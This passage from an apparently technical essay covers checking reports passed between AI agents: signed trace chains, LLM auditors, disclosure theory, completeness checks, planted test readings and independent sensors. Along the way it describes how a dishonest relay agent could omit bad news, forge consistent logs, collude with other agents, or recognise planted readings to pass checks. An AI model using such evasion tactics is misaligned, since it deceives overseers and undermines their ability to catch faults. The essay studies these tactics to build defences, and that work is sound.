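PCM has rules for only four types of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website or other host, and that it wrote a file. Checking "No reading exceeded the limit" would need a new rule and an executor that counts the readings above the limit in the sensor log. But that executor could send the count directly to the coordinator, which would no longer need the relay for that fact. Relays are more useful for tasks such as summarising an engineer's notes, but there is no exact rule for whether a summary is fair.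 Attested records could show which notes the relay opened, but the coordinator would still need a detector or a person to compare the notes with the summary.

### Signed handoffs along a chain

When a report passes through several agents, the coordinator also needs to know what each one received and sent. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verified execution trace for this, designed for systems with no central coordinator, where each agent does part of a task and chooses another agent to do the rest.

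The user starts by signing a message with the task, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it. Each agent then adds a signed message containing:

- the work it has done and the work that remains,
- its own name and the next recipient's,
- the step number and the time,
- the task's identifier, deadline and list of allowed agents,
- a hash of the previous message.

The hash links each message to the one before it. If someone changes, removes or reorders a message in the middle of the trace, the next agent's hash no longer matches. Each agent receives the whole trace with the task, so it can check the trace on arrival.

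Once the task is over, an auditor can recheck every signature and hash. The auditor also checks that the recipient of each message is the sender of the next one, that the steps and times are in order, that nobody has changed the deadline or the list of agents, and that the last message is addressed to the user.

Such a trace could settle the earlier dispute in which the pump relay claims to have sent five high readings and the summariser claims to have received none. The trace contains the relay's signed message, and the summariser's signed message includes a hash of it, so the auditor only has to check whether the relay's message contains the five readings. As with the generals' signed orders, two conflicting messages signed by the relay for the same step would prove that it cheated, if the auditor obtained both.

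Some violations still leave two agents under suspicion. If a recipient rejects a message because its signature is invalid, either the sender sent a bad message or the recipient is accusing it falsely, so the auditor blames both. When a task stalls, the auditor blames the last agent known to have sent it and the agent that should have received it. Laws and colleagues suggest keeping a record of these cases, since a dishonest agent will keep appearing in them while its honest neighbours also build up a history of successful handoffs.

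None of these checks can detect an agent that follows the protocol but lies about its work. To look for such an agent, the auditor uses a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It gives the model a summary of each step, covering the task the agent received, the part it chose to do, its result and what it passed on. The model then classifies an agent as malicious and generates an explanation.

The researchers tested the auditor on 13 kinds of misconduct in teams of four agents with one malicious member. On average, the agents it flagged as responsible included the culprit 98% of the time. The cryptographic checks caught four of these kinds while the task was still running, but they flagged two agents each time. If flagging two agents counts as half right, the average falls to 83%.

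The auditor did worst on the kind of misconduct closest to unfaithful relaying, in which an agent passes a false intermediate result to the next agent. It named the right agent in 83% of those cases, but in only 49% with a different prompt, adapted from earlier research on finding which agent made a mistake.

These results come from traces that always contained a malicious agent. The instructions say that exactly one agent is malicious and require the auditing model to name one even if none stands out, so it would accuse an innocent agent in every honest trace. If it audited 100 traces and only one contained a malicious agent, at least 99 of its accusations would be false. Laws and colleagues expect users to run the audit when they already suspect a problem. For the pump, the coordinator could run it after a re-check finds a false report.

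The protocol also assumes that malicious agents don't collude and that the auditor is trustworthy. If the relay and the summariser colluded, they could replace the message containing the five hot readings with one without them and both sign the new version, and the trace would still look consistent.

Even if the agents don't collude, a trace contains only what they wrote, so it can't reveal readings that the relay left out of its first message. The language model never receives the sensor log, so it can flag the relay as suspect only if something else in the trace looks wrong.

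### What the coordinator still has to trust

Each of these methods proves something different about a report and leaves the coordinator relying on someone.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Whom the coordinator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The relay's signature | Origin: the relay sent this exact report | The relay, to have told the truth |
| Signed messages linked by hashes | Integrity: nobody has altered the history of the handoffs | Every agent, to have described its work truthfully and not to have colluded |
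| An attested record with an inclusion proof | An event: the signer logged that a particular action happened | The signer and the executor |

Attested records are the only evidence in the table that doesn't depend on the relay's honesty. But they can't show that the relay attached every relevant record, or that the data was accurate when it was logged.

The signer is also a very attractive target, because anyone who steals its key can invent log entries, approve requests and send messages in any agent's name. PCM can use independent witnesses, which countersign a checkpoint only if it is consistent with the earlier ones. This makes it hard to rewrite the log unnoticed, but witnesses can't check whether a new entry is true, and they don't countersign the messages.

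Moving trust to the signer can still be worthwhile. A language model's behaviour can change with any web page or document it reads, whereas a signer is ordinary software with a few fixed tasks. The signer can run on a separate machine, and an engineer can inspect its code.

Figuera proposes spreading this trust among the services an agent uses. For each call it receives, a service signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The owner doesn't have to trust the agent or the company that runs it, but at least one of the services has to be honest.

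In the pump example, the database that stores the temperature readings would sign a receipt for the readings it sent to the relay. The coordinator could use the receipt's hash to check a full copy of the readings, but not a summary.

Figuera acknowledges that services have little reason to issue receipts today, and that a service might collude with the agent's operator. An agent that never calls a service also leaves no receipt. PCM doesn't need the service's cooperation because its executor records the call, but then the coordinator has to trust the executor.

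Nobody who gains from the pump's uptime should control the signer or the executor, whichever design the plant chose. If a manager with an uptime bonus could change the executor's code, an attested record of normal temperatures would be no more reliable than the manager's word.

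## Detecting what a relay leaves out

A relay can mislead the coordinator without writing anything false. Suppose the pump relay forwards the 95 normal readings unchanged and leaves out the five hot ones. Every reading it sends matches the sensor log and, if the sensor signs its readings, carries a valid signature. Proof-Carrying Messages would not reveal the omission, because they show that the attached log entries are genuine but not that the relay attached every relevant one.

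An omission is harder to catch than an alteration. An altered value appears in the relay's report, where the coordinator can compare it with the log, but an omission leaves nothing in the report to compare.

### Sampling the source

If a relay omits five of 100 readings, the coordinator could re-check all 95 delivered readings and find no discrepancy. To find an omission, it has to draw readings at random from the log and check whether each one appears in the report. If it draws 20 of the 100, it has a 68% chance of drawing at least one of the five omitted readings. This is the same as its chance of catching at least one of five altered readings by re-checking 20 readings from a full report.

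The coordinator should draw the 20 timestamps itself, after the report arrives. A relay that knew them in advance could include any hot readings from those times and omit the other hot readings.

If the relay sends a summary instead of a list, the coordinator has to compare each drawn reading with the summary. One hot reading contradicts "no overheating" but not "average temperature within limits". When a hot reading doesn't contradict the summary, the coordinator should ask whether that reading is task-critical.

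All this requires access to the source. If the coordinator has no access, it has to decide what to conclude from the relay's silence.

### When the relay is known to have the evidence

Economists have studied the same problem with sellers who know more than buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or state a minimum, such as "at least six", but may not lie. If a box marked "at least six" held seven apples, the seller would have written "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers therefore conclude that it holds exactly six, and that an unlabelled box is empty. A seller with any apples does best by stating the true number.

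The same reasoning applies to a relay. Suppose a pump has a condition score from 0 (about to fail) to 100 (as new), with every value equally likely. The relay has access to the score and acts to make the coordinator's estimate of it as high as possible. If the coordinator assumed an average score of 50 whenever the relay reported nothing, the relay would report every score above 50. Only scores below 50 would then go unreported, so the coordinator should lower its estimate for unreported scores to 25. The relay would then do better by reporting every score above 25. Repeating this reasoning lowers the estimate towards zero, and the relay ends up disclosing everything.

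*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves that a salesman with several pieces of data, who may conceal any of them but may not misreport them, gains nothing by hiding data. The salesman can always disclose everything, so whatever he chooses to report must give the buyer at least as high an estimate as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average. Since the buyer's estimates are right on average and never lower than under full disclosure, they can never be higher either.

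The argument depends on several premises, and each can fail for a relay:

- **The relay cannot lie.** This holds if the coordinator can verify whatever the relay reports, for example because the sensor signs its readings.
- **Reporting costs the relay nothing.** If reporting a score cost the relay the equivalent of 10 points, it would hide scores below 20. The coordinator would take silence to mean 10, which is also what reporting a score of 20 would be worth after the cost.
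- **The coordinator knows that the relay has the evidence.** Otherwise silence might mean that there was nothing to report.
- **The coordinator knows what the relay wants it to believe.** The pump relay's uptime reward makes this clear. If the relay might gain from either a high or a low score, silence could hide both.
- **The coordinator assumes the worst about anything missing.** A trusting coordinator that takes silence to mean an average score gives the relay a reason to hide every score below average.

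Milgrom points out that these premises are strong, because the buyer must be able to verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". The pump's coordinator cannot do this from the relay's report alone.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If the coordinator let the pump relay choose which ten of 100 readings to report, the relay would send the ten coolest. The coordinator could conclude only that the other 90 were at least as hot as the hottest of the ten, so it should choose the ten itself.

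### When the relay may have seen nothing

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why company managers keep quiet about forecasts even when releasing them would not affect the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors can't be sure that a manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one with no news. Duke University's lecture notes *Disclosure models* (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt".

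Suppose the pump relay has a reading of the condition score only half the time. It cannot prove that it has no reading. When it has one, it reports high scores and stays silent about those below some cut-off, t.

When the relay has no reading, the average score is 50. When it has one, it hides it with probability t/100, and the hidden scores average t/2. After silence, the coordinator's best estimate is therefore

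(0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100).

A relay whose score is exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal t. That gives

t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0,

t = 100 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 41.4.

The relay hides every score below about 41.4, even though the coordinator fully understands the relay's strategy. When the relay reports nothing, the coordinator can't assume it is hiding a low score, because in about 71% of these cases the relay has nothing to report.

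The cut-off falls as the relay becomes more likely to have a reading. If that probability is p, the cut-off is 100r / (1 + r), where r = √(1 − p).

| Chance that the relay has a reading | Scores it hides | Share of silences that hide a reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41.4 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 24.0 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 9.1 | 90% |
| 99.9% | Below 3.1 | 97% |

Even a small doubt about whether the relay has a reading lets it hide the worst news, which matters most. Suppose the coordinator should stop the pump if the score is below 5. A relay with a 99% chance of having a reading still hides every such score. After silence, the coordinator's average estimate is 9.1, which looks high enough to keep the pump running. But the chance that the true score is below 5 has risen from 5% to 50%, so the coordinator should send a technician rather than act on the average.

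Outside information can sometimes reveal that a relay is withholding something. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe investors who learn bad news independently, and managers who then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared. Suppose the relay is hiding a score of 35, and a technician hears a grinding noise that lowers the coordinator's estimate to 20. The relay now gains by reporting the 35. If that reading has an earlier timestamp, the coordinator learns that the relay had been withholding it.

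### Completeness checks

Dye's relay can hide bad news because the coordinator doesn't know what it has. Several checks reduce that doubt.

The simplest way to detect omissions is to compare the number of items forwarded with the number expected. If the sensor takes 100 readings a day and the relay forwards 95, the coordinator knows that five are missing. The relay could hide the gap by inventing five normal readings, but the coordinator could find these fabrications by re-checking the report. The expected number must come from the sensor's schedule or another party, because a relay that supplied it could give it as 95. This method doesn't work when nobody knows how many facts to expect, as with an engineer's notes.

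Sequence numbers also identify which readings are missing. The sensor numbers its readings from 1 to 100 and signs each number together with the temperature. If the relay omits the five hot readings, 41 to 45, the coordinator sees the gap and can ask for them. If the relay did the numbering, it could number the other 95 from 1 to 95 and leave no gap. Even when the sensor does the numbering, omitting the last five readings leaves no gap, so the sensor can also sign a closing message that gives the total.

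A count or a gap doesn't show why a reading is missing, since the sensor may have failed or a message may have been lost. But the coordinator now knows there was something to report, so it can ask for the missing readings and treat an unexplained refusal as bad news.

When the coordinator can't know how much to expect, it can require the relay to report every time, even if only to say "nothing found". Dye's relay could then hide a low score only by falsely claiming that it had no reading, and the coordinator could penalise it if the reading turned up. An attested record that the relay had opened the log would make this claim hard to defend. Regular reports also help the coordinator notice when a relay has crashed.

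A weaker rule would ban half-truths, so a relay that reports anything on a subject would have to report everything. This might backfire, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about a model by Beyer and Dye, because a company that would have shared part of what it knows may decide to share nothing. But Dye (2022) finds that a broad definition of half-truths leads managers to disclose more of their private information than a narrow one does. Requiring a report every time avoids the problem by ruling out silence.

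In the same research, a duty to update earlier disclosures doesn't change what managers disclose when they first receive information, but it leads to more disclosure over time. Under such a duty, a pump relay that truthfully reported normal temperatures at nine o'clock would have to send an update if the pump overheated at ten.

In the strongest of these checks, the relay commits to the full record before anyone selects from it. The relay builds a Merkle tree from all 100 readings and sends the coordinator the root and the total. It can then send a short summary. The coordinator picks 20 positions at random, and the relay has to supply those readings with their inclusion proofs. It can't replace a hot reading with a normal one, because the root would no longer match. If it refuses to reveal a reading, the coordinator can assume the reading is hot, by Grossman's argument, because it knows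 the relay has it.

This gives the coordinator the same 68% chance of finding one of the five hot readings, without having to open the log. The relay must commit before it learns which positions the coordinator will check. Otherwise, it could build the tree from normal readings and put any genuine ones in those positions. A commitment also covers only the readings included in it, so the relay could drop the five hot readings beforehand and commit to the other 95. An independent count would reveal the omission, but it would be safer still for the sensor to make the commitment.

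### Omissions without a motive

Three studies from November 2026 found damaging omissions in systems of language-model agents, even though the agents had no evident reason to hide anything. In disclosure theory, by contrast, the sender hides bad news on purpose.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested what happens when an agent delegates its reading. In one experiment in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was the orchestrator, which assigns the work and decides what to do with the results, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 was the sub-agent. The system had to answer 180 questions about invented facts from stores of files. Each store contained the correct record and false ones, and a careful reader could notice that the false ones lacked proper provenance.

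Opus pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 cases when it read the files itself, but when Haiku read them and reported to Opus, its reports included that warning in only 96 cases.

| What Opus had to work with | Cases | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| The files themselves | 180 | 1 (0.6%) |
| A report from Haiku with the warning | 96 | 21 (22%) |
| A report from Haiku without the warning | 84 | 54 (64%) |

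Opus did not treat missing provenance information as a reason for doubt. It also gave a false answer in more than a fifth of the cases where the warning reached it, so getting a warning into the report is only part of the solution.

The table doesn't prove that losing the warning caused the false answers. Wang and Mannby call the result associational, because Haiku decided what to include and the experiment did not randomize this. Reports that lacked the warning may also have been more misleading in other ways. With a different kind of false record, the warning survived in 55 of 180 reports, but its loss did not predict false answers. Opus gave false answers in 4 of the 55 cases with the warning and 16 of the 125 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

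There is better evidence that the sub-agent's ability matters. When a second copy of Opus did the reading, the orchestrator gave no false answers in 180 cases. Delegating to Haiku also did no harm when the store contained no false records. Haiku may often have failed to notice the problem. If so, a penalty for leaving it out would not have helped.

Wang and Mannby also tested remedies on a smaller set of 40 cases. Without any safeguard, the system gave 15 false answers. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. The difference between those two remedies could be due to chance. Telling the orchestrator to read the record itself reduced the number to zero. In a separate simulation, five models given only a misled agent's report were wrong at least 94.7% of the time. When given the source record, they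 were never wrong in 780 trials.

A sub-agent can also fail to report that it could not find something. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had language models search the web to answer factual questions, such as countries' economic growth rates. Either a single agent did everything, or an orchestrator sent questions to sub-agents and received only their final answers. In one example, the orchestrator told a sub-agent to use the World Bank's website, but the site blocked it. The sub-agent did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that met the same block.

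When a website refused access, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly. Accuracy was 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 52% when it could choose whether to. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that unreported failures contribute to this gap, since a single agent can see which page failed and try another. These failures may not explain the whole gap, because delegation also reduced accuracy on recent facts more generally.

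The researchers then told the sub-agents to report every page they could not open, a form of mandatory "nothing found" report. They tested this on questions about economic growth in 2025.

| Model and type of delegation | Accuracy before | Accuracy with failure reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional | 43% | 51% |
| GPT-5, required | 35% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS, optional | 70% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS, required | 73% | 64% |

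GPT-5 improved a little but remained far below the 89% it achieved as a single agent, while GPT-OSS got worse. Each figure comes from only 30 prompts, so changes of this size could be due to chance. Still, the results give little reason to expect failure reports alone to solve the problem. The orchestrator also has to respond to them sensibly, for example by trying another source.

Omissions also happen in the other direction, when an orchestrator instructs a sub-agent. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had language models build AI agents for business tasks. The orchestrator acted as the relay. It interviewed a simulated customer, then delegated the programming to a sub-agent that saw only what the orchestrator wrote.

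Some of the finished programs needed a field's exact name to read attached documents, and the orchestrator knew that name. In 29 of 292 builds, it never passed the name on. One program, meant to review a contract, looked for the document under three other names and never found it. In the contract-review task, where most of these omissions occurred, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Weaker models probably account for part of that gap, because they omitted the name more often. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never omitted it.

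Srivastava and colleagues could measure these omissions because they knew exactly what the sub-agent needed. They searched the orchestrator's instructions for the field name, which let them separate three causes of failure: the orchestrator never learned the field name, the orchestrator knew it but didn't pass it on, or the sub-agent received it and still made a mistake. They could not do the same for business rules or the customer's answers, because an orchestrator can paraphrase those, so the total number of omissions was probably higher than they measured.

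They propose giving the sub-agent the specification as a file, so the orchestrator no longer has to decide which names to copy. The pump relay could likewise attach the signed sensor log to its summary. The coordinator can leave the log on disk and search it only when a decision depends on what the summary left out, since putting the whole log into its context would defeat much of the purpose of delegating.

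## When the relay controls everything the checker sees

Each check so far has relied on something the relay couldn't change, such as a signed sensor log, a witness that read the log separately, or a motor that burned out. If the relay controls all the evidence, no check can work, however well the coordinator reasons.

### Two days that look the same

The coordinator's view is everything it receives, including the relay's report, the logs and any cross-reports. If every possible view is as likely in one state of the world as in another, any rule based only on the view reaches each decision with the same probability in both states.

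The proof takes a few lines on the pump example. On a cool day, the relay receives 100 normal readings and forwards them. On a hot day, it replaces the five hot readings with normal ones of the kind a cool day would produce. It edits its log to match and gives the same altered list to every agent the coordinator might ask. Whatever rule the coordinator uses, let s(v) be the probability that it stops the pump after seeing view v. Then, adding up over all possible views,

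P(stop | hot) = Σ P(v | hot) × s(v) = Σ P(v | cool) × s(v) = P(stop | cool).

If the coordinator stops the pump on 90% of hot days, it also stops the pump on 90% of cool days. According to *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), a checking rule can be right every time only if no view can occur both when a claim is true and when it is false.

A forgery can work without being perfect. The total-variation distance between two states is the most that the probability of any set of views can differ between them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proves that the probability that an agent acts without first asking the user a question can differ between two look-alike worlds by at most this distance. By the same bound, if the relay's forgeries leave a distance of 0.1, a coordinator that stops the pump on 5% of cool days can stop it on at most 15% of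 hot days.

The coordinator can still use what it knew before the report. Suppose the pump overheats on one day in 20. If the relay would send the same report whether or not the pump was overheating, the chance of overheating is still 5% after the report arrives. If overheating would ruin the $10,000 motor, the expected loss is $500, so the coordinator should pay $5 to send a technician whatever the relay reports.

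Sending the technician works because it is a good decision on both hot and cool days. More generally, *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that an agent can always act correctly if and only if some action is correct in every world that fits what the agent sees. If k of these worlds each need a different action, even the best random choice succeeds only 1/k of the time in the worst case.

Payments based on the view can't solve the problem either. Suppose the relay cares only about its pay and the uptime reward, and both depend solely on what the coordinator sees and does. Each message is then worth the same to the relay on a hot day as on a cool one, so if "normal" is the most profitable report on cool days, it is also the most profitable on hot days. A flat fee with no uptime reward would make the relay indifferent between messages, but then it would have no reason to read the log.

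### When the premises hold

The argument has three premises: the relay is the only observer, it controls the evidence, and no later outcome reveals the truth.

In computer systems, the relay is often not the only possible observer. A coding sub-agent may return only a summary, but the parent agent can usually open the same files. The relay is more likely to be the only observer of an unrecorded phone call or a web page that has since changed. Other agents count as observers only if they saw the source themselves and can reach the coordinator without going through the relay. If the relay is the only observer, peer prediction can't help because there is no useful peer to compare it with.

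Controlling the evidence takes skill as well as access. If the relay forgets to edit one log, or copies the same five normal readings every time, the hot and cool days no longer look alike. A language model can avoid some of these mistakes by writing a plausible account from scratch. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that a supervisor who sees only text can't tell whether a model knows something or is plausibly making it up. It compares this with a 1985 result about computer networks, where a crashed machine can look the same as a slow one. The argument holds for fabrications that leave no clues, but many real ones leave some. Disclosure theory also doesn't help against forgery, because a relay that can invent a normal reading never has to stay silent.

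A long series of reports is harder to fake than a single one. Suppose the coordinator knows from the manufacturer that this kind of pump overheats on 5% of days. An honest relay would have only a 0.6% chance of reporting 100 normal days in a row. To avoid suspicion, the relay would have to report overheating about 5% of the time. It could report overheating on the wrong days, but the pump would stop as often as with honest reports, so the relay would gain little or no uptime.

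In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a related result about hidden messages. A monitor that judges outputs one at a time can't detect a systematic substitution if and only if the substitution doesn't change how often the monitor sees each kind of output. Checking frequencies can therefore remove much of the motive for lying, but the coordinator can't use it to find out which days were hot.

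A later outcome will reveal the truth in some tasks but not in others. A hidden fault may eventually destroy a motor, but if a summary leaves out the best candidate for a job, people may never find out.

### More reasoning and more agents

Heng tested whether extra reasoning could make up for a missing fact. In each of 40 tasks, three teams made, reversed and reapplied changes to a shared setting, and a language model had to work out which change was current. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last event. When Heng hid that event, three histories fitted the log, so a guess would be right about 13 times in 40. Extra reasoning, reviewers and majority votes each gave between 12 and 17 correct answers, none significantly better than chance. When one added sentence stated the missing event, the model solved all 40 again.

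Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove more generally that a network of agents can't have a lower expected loss than a single ideal decision-maker with all the same outside information. The agents' messages depend only on that information and perhaps some random choices, so the ideal decision-maker could reproduce the whole discussion alone. So a critic who only rereads the pump relay's report can't improve on the best decision the report already allows, but a reading from another sensor might.

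Ao and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini on 200 multiple-choice questions. A single agent answered 90.7% correctly. Accuracy was 41.2% with a chain of two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

Those figures are a poor guide to how much a faithful relay would lose, because the first agent was told to analyse the question without answering it, and the later agents never saw the question. On a set of 50 questions, three-agent chains scored 58.1% when they passed on prose but 75.2% when they passed on a probability for each answer. The theorem limits how well a chain can do, but it doesn't predict how far below that limit the chain will score.

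Outside information helped only when the model didn't already have it. In a separate test on 200 fictional entities, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. On the ordinary questions, an agent with access to Wikipedia scored 87.2%, no better than the agent without it.

Ao and colleagues show that delegation can't create evidence, but it can still help a coordinator use the evidence it has. Unlike an ideal decision-maker, a real coordinator may miss things in a long log that a sub-agent would find.

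### A gate that reads only the transcript

*Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) applies the look-alike argument to agents that learn from their own notes. An orchestrator and its worker agents propose lessons for a shared memory, and a gate decides which to keep. A self-contained gate receives only the text the agents generate, while a grounded gate also receives a signal from the environment, such as a test result or a simulator's state.

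The proof uses two environments in which the agents write identical text but the lessons have opposite effects. "Open the bypass valve" might help in one plant and do harm in another. Let e be the system's error, on a scale from 0 to 1. A helpful lesson changes e to (1 − κ)e, and a harmful one changes it to κ + (1 − κ)e, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If e starts at 0.3 and κ is 0.5, one lesson lowers the error to 0.15 in the first plant and raises it to 0.65 in the second.

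A self-contained gate sees the same text in both plants, so it accepts the same lessons with the same probability. Let S be the sum of the two plants' errors. Each accepted lesson changes S to

(1 − κ)S + κ.

This is a weighted average of S and 1. Both errors start at the same value, which is at most 0.5, so S starts at no more than 1, and accepting lessons can't lower S. So at least one plant must end with an average error at least as high as it had at the start. A gate that accepts everything moves both errors towards 0.5.

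A grounded gate can accept a lesson in one plant and reject it in the other. If a helpful lesson appears in a quarter of rounds, the average error in each plant falls from 0.3 to about 0.02 after 20 rounds.

The theorem doesn't apply when the checker can confirm from the text alone that it is correct, as with a fully checkable proof. In the pump example, the coordinator can check from the report alone whether the relay calculated the average correctly, but not whether the numbers came from today's log.

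In experiments, text-only gates did better than the theorem's worst case. The next table shows which proposals each gate accepted and the system's final risk (lower is better).

| Gate | Harmful proposals accepted | Helpful proposals accepted | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Reads only the text | 34.5% | 72.8% | 0.28 |
| Also sees the environment | 6.2% | 85.4% | 0.14 |

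The text-only gate was useful, presumably because the text often contained clues about which proposals would help. It failed when those clues went out of date. In one game, the best choice changed halfway through while the notes in memory stayed the same. The text-only gate didn't detect the change within 20 rounds, while a grounded gate that re-evaluated its existing memory detected it after 1.2 rounds on average.

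A gate with access to the environment can still make mistakes. Chen and colleagues attribute the 6.2% of harmful proposals that got through to differences between the gate's score and the true goal. Noise also lets harmful proposals through. A gate that relied on one noisy test accepted 28.4% of them, compared with 6.8% when it averaged five tests.

In this setting, the two plants happen to produce the same text, and nobody is trying to deceive the gate. A dishonest relay can create such a pair on purpose, so a coordinator that reads only its transcript has even less reason to rely on clues in the wording.

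### Locating the fault in a chain

Look-alike cases also limit how well a coordinator can identify which agent in a chain is responsible. *Protocols and Lower Bounds for Failure Localization in the Internet*, by Barak, Goldberg and Xiao, gave the first formal definitions of security for the same problem in computer networks. An honest sender passes packets along a chain of nodes to an honest receiver, and any node between them may drop or change packets.

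*Towards Securing Interdomain Routing on the Internet* (Goldberg, 2009) describes a method for detecting the loss in which the sender and receiver share a secret key and compare short summaries of the traffic. No other node has to take part, and the method can monitor up to a billion packets with only two control messages and 200 to 600 bytes of storage at each end.

Finding the faulty link is much harder, because every node on the path has to share secret keys with the sender and carry out cryptographic operations. Suppose node 2 shares no secret with the sender or with node 1. In one case, node 3 is malicious and ignores everything from node 2, which truthfully reports the problem. In the other, node 1 is malicious, drops the packets, and sends the sender a fake complaint from node 2 about node 3. The sender can't tell these cases apart, because without a secret to authenticate node 2's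 messages, node 1 can imitate them perfectly.

The sender receives the same messages in both cases, so it must blame the same link. A correct answer has to be a link that touches the malicious node, but no link touches both node 1 and node 3. The sender is therefore wrong in at least one of the cases.

Even when every node takes part, the sender can identify only a link, just as conflicting receipts leave two agents under suspicion.

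In a chain of AI agents also, if one agent keeps no authenticated record, a neighbour may be able to invent that agent's account of what happened. A plant that owns all its agents can require them to keep such records. Goldberg doubts that this is practical on the internet, where each node may belong to a different business with little incentive to take part. A chain of agents from several companies would face the same difficulty.

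But the network model assumes an honest sender that knows what it sent. In the pump example, the first relay in the chain is itself a suspect, so the sensor would have to act as the sender. Packets are also meant to arrive unchanged, whereas a summary is supposed to differ from its source.

### A second sensor

The most direct solution is to get evidence through a channel the relay doesn't control. Mahran proves that a relay that controls one channel can pass off one situation as another only if every other channel gives the same reading in both.

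Suppose the pump can be normal, have blocked coolant or have a worn bearing. The relay can report any of these states. The plant also has a power meter.

| True situation | Power meter | What the relay can report without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 kW | Normal or blocked coolant |
| Blocked coolant | 10 kW | Normal or blocked coolant |
| Worn bearing | 13 kW | Worn bearing |

The power meter stops the relay from hiding a worn bearing, but the relay can still hide blocked coolant. A coolant-flow meter would help reveal the blockage. A second power meter wouldn't, because it would only distinguish the same cases as the first. Asking the relay to explain its report doesn't add a comparable check, because the relay controls the explanation too.

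Mahran's result assumes that the coordinator compares the channels and that the relay can't disturb the other channels. If the meter's reading reaches the coordinator through the relay, the meter offers no protection.

If the relay can alter only some of the checker's evidence, the checker keeps some protection. Suppose a second thermometer indicates overheating on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool days. By the total-variation bound, the coordinator can stop the pump at most 80 percentage points more often on hot days than on cool ones. If the relay can change the reading to normal on half of the hot days, the thermometer indicates overheating on only 45% of hot days, and the maximum difference falls to 35 percentage points.

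### Access to the source and earlier recordings

Opening the log directly helps only if the checker would see something different on hot days than on cool ones. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* gives the example of a lookup tool that returns only the first matching reservation. It returns one result whether the customer has one reservation or two, though the details of that reservation may still offer a clue. A tool that returned only the pump's latest reading could miss the five hot ones in the same way.

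The relay must also have no control over which file the coordinator opens. If the relay supplies the file name, it can direct the coordinator to yesterday's log. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls a check self-attested when the party being checked supplies the value the check relies on. The remedy is to use a value that party can't control, such as a file address from the plant's own configuration.

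They also describe vacuous checks, which pass because what they should examine is absent. A test for "no reading above the limit" passes on an empty file. In 57 automated workflows, the researchers found 47 checks of this kind that had already passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known sources, so it never examined a citation to an unknown one. The pump's coordinator should therefore check that the log contains all 100 readings before it looks for hot ones.

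If the relay can rewrite the log, reading it gives the coordinator no independent evidence of what the relay received. If the relay can delete entries but not invent them, an independent count of the entries will still show that some are missing.

If a source will disappear, the plant can record its information before the relay reads it. A recorder between the sensor and the relay would keep the five hot readings even if the relay later changed its own copy. The coordinator then has to trust the recorder, much as it has to trust the signer of an attested log.

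The relay must not control when the recorder runs. If it can switch the recorder off but not alter existing entries, those entries remain reliable and the interruption is a warning. Recording is also less useful when the relay decides what to observe, because a complete record of a web search shows every page the relay opened but not the pages it chose to avoid.

### Planted readings

The operator can also add to the source items with known answers. For example, it could insert a few false high-temperature readings into the pump's log and tell the coordinator which ones they are. The coordinator checks whether the relay reports them, then ignores them when deciding about the pump.

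If the relay omits half of all hot readings at random, there is a 97% chance that it will omit at least one of five planted ones. If it reports all 30 planted readings, the operator can be 95% confident that it omits fewer than 10% of readings like them.

These calculations assume that the relay can't distinguish planted readings from real ones. Goldberg describes how this assumption can fail in networks, where an attacker that recognises monitoring traffic can deliver it and drop everything else. Suppose the relay recognises 90% of the planted readings and reports those, but hides every other hot reading. Five planted readings then give only a 41% chance of catching it. If it recognises all of them, it will pass every test while hiding every real hot reading.

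The operator should therefore vary the temperatures and times of the planted readings, store the list of them where the relay can't read it, and keep introducing new kinds. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks until none accepted any of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. When they introduced new kinds of damage without changing the checks, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of the newly damaged work. A relay that the operator has tuned on one set of planted readings could similarly look reliable until the set changes.

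Even well-disguised items measure only how the relay treats similar readings. They can't show whether it hid a particular real one.

### Outcomes observed later

The coordinator can also wait for events that the relay can't prevent. How much it learns from them depends on how strongly they are linked to the hidden fact. Suppose a pump overheats on 5% of days, and its motor burns out on 10% of those days and 2% of other days. If the relay always reports normal temperatures, a burnout raises the probability that the pump overheated that day from 5% to only 21%.

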